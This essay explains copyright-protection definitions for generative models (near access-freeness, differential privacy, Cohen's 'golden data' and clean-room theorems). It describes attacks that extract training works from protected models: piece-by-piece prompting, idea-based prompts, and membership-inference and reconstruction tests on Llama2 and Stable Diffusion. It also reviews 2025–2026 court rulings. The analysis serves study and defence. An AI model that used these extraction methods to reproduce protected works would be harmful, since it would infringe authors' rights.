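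The term "golden" comes from Vyas and colleagues, who used it for a small dataset with no unlicensed material. Cohen argues that excluding unlicensed material is not enough, because even a licensed derivative can lead a model to copy the original without a licence. Cohen's definition allows unlicensed works, as long as no protected expression occurs twice. A dataset that meets this definition will normally continue to meet it, since expiring copyrights only relax the condition and nothing already in the dataset can derive from a future work. A court could change that by extending copyright to a new class of existing works.

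The second part of Cohen's response concerns the user. Companies that want to build a product compatible with a competitor's sometimes use a clean room, in which a team works from a description of what the competitor's product does and never sees the product itself. Any resulting similarity is independent creation. Cohen applies this idea to a user who produces one finished work by prompting a model, perhaps many times and with outside knowledge. In the imaginary clean room for a work C, the same user works with a model trained on the same data minus everything that derives from C.

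A user is blameless at level β if, for every copyrighted work C and whatever the user knows, the chance of copying in the clean room for C is at most β. A smaller β means a more careful user. Copying here means ending up with something substantially similar to C, or to any copyrighted work from which nothing in the training data derives. A training method gives clean-room protection if it keeps the real chance of copying any copyrighted work low for all blameless users.

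Cohen's Theorem 8.2 shows that DP provides this protection on golden data. Let N be the number of copyrighted works from which something in the dataset derives. If training satisfies DP with allowances ε and δ, a user who is blameless at level β copies with a probability of at most

(e^ε·N + 1)·β + N·δ.

Because the data are golden, removing everything that derives from C removes at most one record, so the real dataset and the clean-room dataset are either identical or neighbours. The user's finished work depends on the data only through the model, so the DP inequality also applies to it. The chance of copying C is therefore at most e^ε·β + δ, and summing over the N works gives N·(e^ε·β + δ). If nothing in the data derives from a work, the clean room is the same as the real situation, so the chance of copying any such work is at most β in total. Adding the two amounts gives the bound.

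### What the bound is worth

Cohen illustrates the theorem with ε = 5 and N = 200,000. Stephen King, writing his next bestseller, might accept a risk of only 10⁻⁹, while someone writing a wedding toast might accept 0.1. Cohen gives the required β as about 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁶, but these figures do not follow from the formula. Since e⁵ is about 148, the factor in front of β is about 30 million. Ignoring δ, King needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the toast writer one of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. With a β of 10⁻⁶, the toast writer's bound would be about 30, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

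The correction matters because Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. The wedding toast needs a β at the low end of that range, and the novel needs one far below it. δ is not always negligible either. If δ is one in a million, N·δ alone is 0.2, twice the risk that the toast writer would accept.

The bound on the risk is lower for smaller datasets. With N = 20,000, ε = 1 and β = 10⁻⁹, and again ignoring δ, the risk is at most about 1 in 18,000. Cohen also considers the factor N much too pessimistic, since a photorealistic bird will never resemble Dr. Seuss's Cat in the Hat. Cohen expects that a better bound would count only the works whose ideas come close to what the user is making. Such a bound would be considerably lower, but Cohen has not proved one.

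At ε = 5, missing a duplicate when cleaning the data greatly weakens the protection for the duplicated work. By group privacy, a second record that derives from the same work multiplies that work's share of the bound by another 148. The guarantee still holds for the other works that meet the golden condition.

### Where golden data is feasible, and who pays

Making a dataset golden is much harder than removing duplicates. The test depends on vague legal standards and on works outside the dataset. For example, two pictures may both derive from a photograph the dataset lacks. Cohen thinks experts could decide most pairs with confidence and that a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive. Twenty thousand items make about 200 million pairs, so software would have to check most of them. A developer could also commission new works with known sources, or buy data from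 a supplier who records which works each item derives from.

Cohen calls the task hopeless for the enormous datasets that companies use to pre-train general-purpose models, and suggests fine-tuning an existing model on a smaller golden set instead. The theorem then covers only the fine-tuning data. The clean room still contains the existing model, with whatever it memorised in pre-training, and a user of such a model may find it hard to reach a small β.

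Nobody can check β, not even the user. Cohen therefore proposes a liability rule that doesn't depend on it. The model's provider would pay for an infringement if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts for both sides could examine and testify about. By comparison, OpenAI's terms of service withhold protection if the user modified the output or combined it with other products, and a dispute about that could require reconstructing how the user made the work. Under Cohen's rule, providers could decide how much to spend on cleaning their data and how much risk to carry, and might pass some of the liability on to their suppliers.

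Cohen says the proposal describes where liability should lie, not where it lies now, and concedes that the need for golden data and DP is a serious drawback. Cohen also calls the number of appearances a clear question of fact, which is true for verbatim copies. For derivatives, the experts would first have to agree on whether a training item takes protected expression from the plaintiff's work or only its ideas, and that kind of question is already difficult to settle in copyright trials.

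## What protecting only outputs gives up

Vyas and colleagues allow a model's weights to encode the entire training set, as long as no output comes close to a protected work. This spares developers from having to train with differential privacy, but it can leave whole works inside the model. A persistent user may be able to extract them piece by piece, and a court may decide that a model containing a work is itself a copy of that work.

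### Many prompts

NAF limits each answer separately. If a user asks t questions and every answer satisfies the condition with the same k, the limit for the whole series is a factor of 2^(kt). With k = 1 and 1,000 questions, that factor is 2^1000. DP covers the trained model, and nothing anyone later does with the model can weaken the guarantee. With ε = 1, removing one record changes the probability of any series of answers by a factor of at most e, however long the series is. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (Chen, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) points out that private prediction shares NAF's weakness because it also covers one answer at a time.

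Repeating a prompt does little to help a user copy a work. Suppose k is 10 and a safe model would reproduce C with probability 2^(−1000). The protected model then reproduces C with probability at most 2^(−990) per attempt, so a user who sends the same prompt a million times and keeps the closest answer succeeds with probability at most about 2^(−970). Requesting a work in short pieces is more dangerous. Suppose the user types in the first sentence of a novel and keeps asking for the next word, which a safe model would guess correctly one time in a thousand. At k = 10 the protected model may give the right word every time, so 100,000 requests could reproduce a whole novel.

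Cohen's Theorem 3.5 shows that for every k above zero, some model satisfies NAF and still lets a user rebuild the entire training set word for word. The safe model in the proof ignores all data and returns random bits, so it has had no access to any work. For k = 10, it returns ten bits at a time. The protected model treats the prompt as a position in the training set and returns the ten bits stored there. The safe model would produce those ten bits with probability 2^(−10) and the protected model produces them with certainty, so k is exactly 10. A user can rebuild a million-bit training set with 100,000 prompts.

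If k is below 1, the protected model returns a single bit that is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. At k = 0.1, it is right about 53.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the safe model. The user can still extract every bit by repeating each prompt and taking the majority answer, although a smaller k makes this slower. At k = 0.1, about 7,200 repetitions per bit, or roughly seven billion prompts in total, are enough to recover all million bits with 99 per cent confidence.

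No developer would build this model on purpose, and a model that had memorised some books would not store them in a form so easy to extract. Cohen adds that the construction works with a more realistic safe model if the protected model hides the data in a subtle bias of its ordinary answers. The theorem shows that the definition permits such models. It is damaging because one fixed procedure works for every training set, so the user need not know anything about the works it recovers. Cohen calls a training method "tainted" if some fixed user can copy from any dataset in this way, knowing at most the ideas of a work, and argues that no adequate definition of copyright protection should allow it. Saha, Huang and colleagues, in *The Access–Similarity Lens*, extend the construction to a single chosen work. Their user can both confirm that the work was in the training data and reconstruct it,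 again for any k above zero.

### A work returned from its ideas

Cohen's Theorem 3.4, which builds on an observation by Thomas Steinke, needs only one prompt. It concerns CP-Δ, the algorithm that takes the lower of two models' probabilities for each output. CP-Δ accepts any training method, so Cohen supplies a contrived one that trains an ordinary model and also stores each work in a table under a description of its ideas. If a prompt matches a description, the resulting model returns the work. Otherwise it uses the ordinary model.

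Suppose C is in the first half of the data and no other work has the same ideas. Given those ideas as a prompt, q₁ returns C with certainty. The second model, q₂, has no entry for those ideas and falls back on its ordinary model, which gives C a probability of, say, 2^(−1000). The minimum of the two probabilities is 2^(−1000) for C and 0 for every other output. CP-Δ then divides by the sum of the minimums, which is also 2^(−1000), so the combined model returns C with probability 1. In Cohen's illustration, a short summary of the advice in Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* makes the model return the whole book, although the summary contains none of the book's protected expression.

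This doesn't contradict the theorem about CP-Δ, which lets k vary with the prompt. Here k is 1,000 bits, so the limit on the chance of copying is 2^1000 · 2^(−1000) = 1, which rules nothing out. A developer could refuse to answer whenever k exceeds a fixed ceiling. CP-k, which draws outputs from an ordinary model and rejects any that are far less likely under a safe model, comes close to doing this, because on such a prompt it would keep rejecting C and never answer. But a ceiling would not stop the slow extraction in Theorem 3.5, where k is small on every prompt.

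A DP learner could not keep such a table, because deleting one record would visibly change it. Cohen still accepts that NAF may give useful protection in many natural settings, and uses both theorems to dispute the claim that it provably prevents copying. Cohen also considers an attack on image generators by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2024) good evidence that CP-k may fail to prevent infringement in practice.

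### What Chen and colleagues measured

The theorems leave open how much real models leak and whether DP's protection is worth the loss in model quality. Chen and colleagues took up the second question in 2024. They accept that DP is mathematically the stricter condition, but note that the guarantees in Vyas, Kakade and Barak's paper have a k of roughly 10 to 1,000 bits, which is an ε of about 7 to 690 in DP's units. DP requires little noise when ε is that large, so it was unclear whether NAF algorithms would still produce better models than DP.

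Vyas, Kakade and Barak trained a small language model of four million parameters to predict the next word in posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, counting all of a user's posts as a single record. (They list a comparison of DP with CP-k among their contributions, but the experiment they describe uses CP-Δ.) CP-Δ barely affected performance. The combined model predicted 22.6 per cent of the test words correctly, against 22.2 per cent for a model trained on all the data without protection, though its loss, a finer measure of error, was slightly higher at 3.50 against 3.45. They concluded that DP "costs significantly" as a way to ensure NAF. They concede that the model is less expressive than modern ones, so the result is weak evidence about large systems.

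In their other experiments, they copied 600 training passages 40 times each and prompted the models with the first ten tokens of a passage. Without protection, the model often continued with something close to the original, and CP-Δ made this much less common. But when they lowered CP-k's threshold to 1, k stayed above 1 for most prompts, because the extra rejections add to k. The disagreement between the two safe models limits how low k can go, whereas a developer who uses DP can always strengthen the guarantee by adding noise. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar for NAF, such as making the model choose its words more randomly. This lowered k in their tests but is likely to make the text less coherent.

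### Attacks on fine-tuned models

Saha and colleagues tested larger models. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on abstracts of mathematics papers and on short stories. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Pokémon pictures and on LAION-MI, a sample of web images. Each training set had 1,000 items. They compared unprotected models with models protected by CP-k and models trained with DP at ε between 5 and 50.

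One attack was membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given item was in the training data. The table gives the percentage of training items that the attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of other items. Guessing would identify 1 per cent. The CP-k column is for the strictest filter tested, which accepts a quarter of the outputs.

| Training data | Unprotected | CP-k | DP, ε = 50 | DP, ε = 5 |
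|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics abstracts | 85.2 | 82.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Stories | 83.0 | 68.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Pokémon pictures | 70.5 | 79.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| LAION-MI | 4.0 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

DP reduced the attack's success almost to that of guessing, even at ε = 50, while CP-k made little difference. The apparent increases under CP-k for the two image sets are within the margins of error. But the attack uses the model's token probabilities or internal noise estimates, which CP-k does not alter. The filter only withholds some items from the attacker. Copyright law, unlike privacy, doesn't require a model to hide which works it learned from. A successful attack can help a plaintiff prove access, but it does not show that the model copied anything.

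The second attack, reconstruction, is more relevant to copyright. The attacker gives the model the title, caption or writing prompt of a training item, draws ten outputs, and keeps the one that looks most like memorised material. Saha and colleagues then measure how closely it resembles the original. DP made close matches much rarer on both kinds of data, whereas CP-k reduced them only a little, even with the strictest filter. For images, the difference was clearest on measures of perceived similarity. Few reconstructions were close to the original pixel by pixel under any method. The number of close matches is not a count of infringing copies, because two pictures can look alike when they share a subject and a layout.

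Two features of the design favour DP. First, the private image models went through the data 25 times in larger batches and the unprotected ones 50 times, so the private ones received about an eighth as many updates. The private language models also trained for fewer rounds. Lighter training, rather than the privacy mechanism, may explain some of the fall in memorisation. Second, Saha and colleagues fixed the share of outputs that CP-k accepts instead of its threshold, k. Even when CP-k accepts only the best quarter, k could be very large if the two safe models disagree strongly with the main one. Cohen objected to the same shortcut in an earlier test, because the theorem about CP-k assumes a fixed threshold.

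DP lowered some measures of quality but not all. At ε = 5, an automatic score for image quality fell from 0.812 to 0.729 on the Pokémon pictures and from 0.653 to 0.589 on LAION-MI. Story fluency fell from 3.86 to 3.58 at ε = 5 but was 3.87 at ε = 50, and the fluency of the abstracts hardly changed. Text from the private models was more predictable to a separate language model than text from the unprotected ones, which counts as an improvement, though bland text would also score well. DP did better than the strictest CP-k filter on both image sets at matching the statistics of real images.

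These drawbacks look smaller than those Chen and colleagues reported, probably because Saha and colleagues started from models that had already learned to write or draw. A model has much less to learn in private fine-tuning than in private training from scratch. But private fine-tuning protects only the 1,000 new items, not works the original model had already memorised.

The formal guarantee against membership inference is much weaker than the measured protection. Saha and colleagues prove that an attack's success rate is at most e^ε times its rate of false accusations, plus δ. At ε = 5 and a false-accusation rate of 1 per cent, this limit is 148 per cent, so it rules nothing out, and a better attack might succeed where theirs failed. The guarantee against reconstruction is stronger. The chance of rebuilding a work is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it without the model, plus δ.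 If that guess would succeed with probability 2^(−1000), an ε of 50 raises it only to about 2^(−928). Nearly all of the remaining risk then comes from δ, which they set to 10⁻⁵. An ε too large to guarantee that membership stays hidden can therefore still prevent the reconstruction of a long work that appears in only one record.

### Whether the weights are a copy

Saha and colleagues chose to test what a model contains because of a legal argument that A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, two of NAF's earlier critics, make in *The Files Are in the Computer*. As Saha and colleagues summarise it, a model is itself a copy of a work if training has left protected expression from that work in the weights and someone can extract it. How often users actually extract it doesn't matter. This argument would undercut a defence OpenAI has used, that users who obtain copied text are misusing the model.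 Haviv and colleagues reject the argument and would judge a model by its outputs.

European courts have disagreed about whether a model can itself be a copy of works it was trained on. In November 2025 the Regional Court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists. The court held that song lyrics memorised in a model were reproductions, as were the chatbot's outputs. In the same month the High Court in London ruled for Stability AI against Getty Images. It held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because the model did not store the photographs it had learned from.

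Neither ruling has settled the matter. The OpenAI case was still under appeal at the end of July 2026, according to the German music site laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. On 31 July 2026 the Munich court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates music, but that ruling was not yet final either. According to Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026), a central question in the Suno case is whether the model stores the songs.

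None of these cases was about NAF or DP, so their implications for the choice between the two can only be inferred. If weights that hold a work are a copy of it, NAF doesn't prevent that copying, because it restricts only outputs. CP-Δ keeps two models running, and each may have memorised works in its half of the data. CP-k adds a third model trained on everything. The developer would then possess infringing copies even if the system never produced an infringing output. Publishing the weights would increase the risk, since anyone could run one of the models without the other or switch off the filter. Saha and colleagues also favour DP for this reason, though they consider it stricter than necessary and hope for methods designed for the purpose.

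Differential privacy would help less with the works in the Suno case, which included "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", because famous songs appear repeatedly in a training set.

If only outputs can infringe, NAF's relaxation makes more sense, because a developer can keep the quality of ordinary training and control the model's outputs. An adviser to the European Union's highest court has focused on outputs, suggesting that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini model, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Even if only outputs can infringe, the developer would have to deal with users who assemble a work from many short answers, for example by limiting how much each user can ask about the same text.

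According to *KI-Urteil*, the Suno ruling bars the company from training its model on certain songs without permission. NAF and DP both assume that the developer may train on a protected work, and limit only the work's effect on the trained model or its outputs. Meeting either definition would therefore not be a defence against such a ban.
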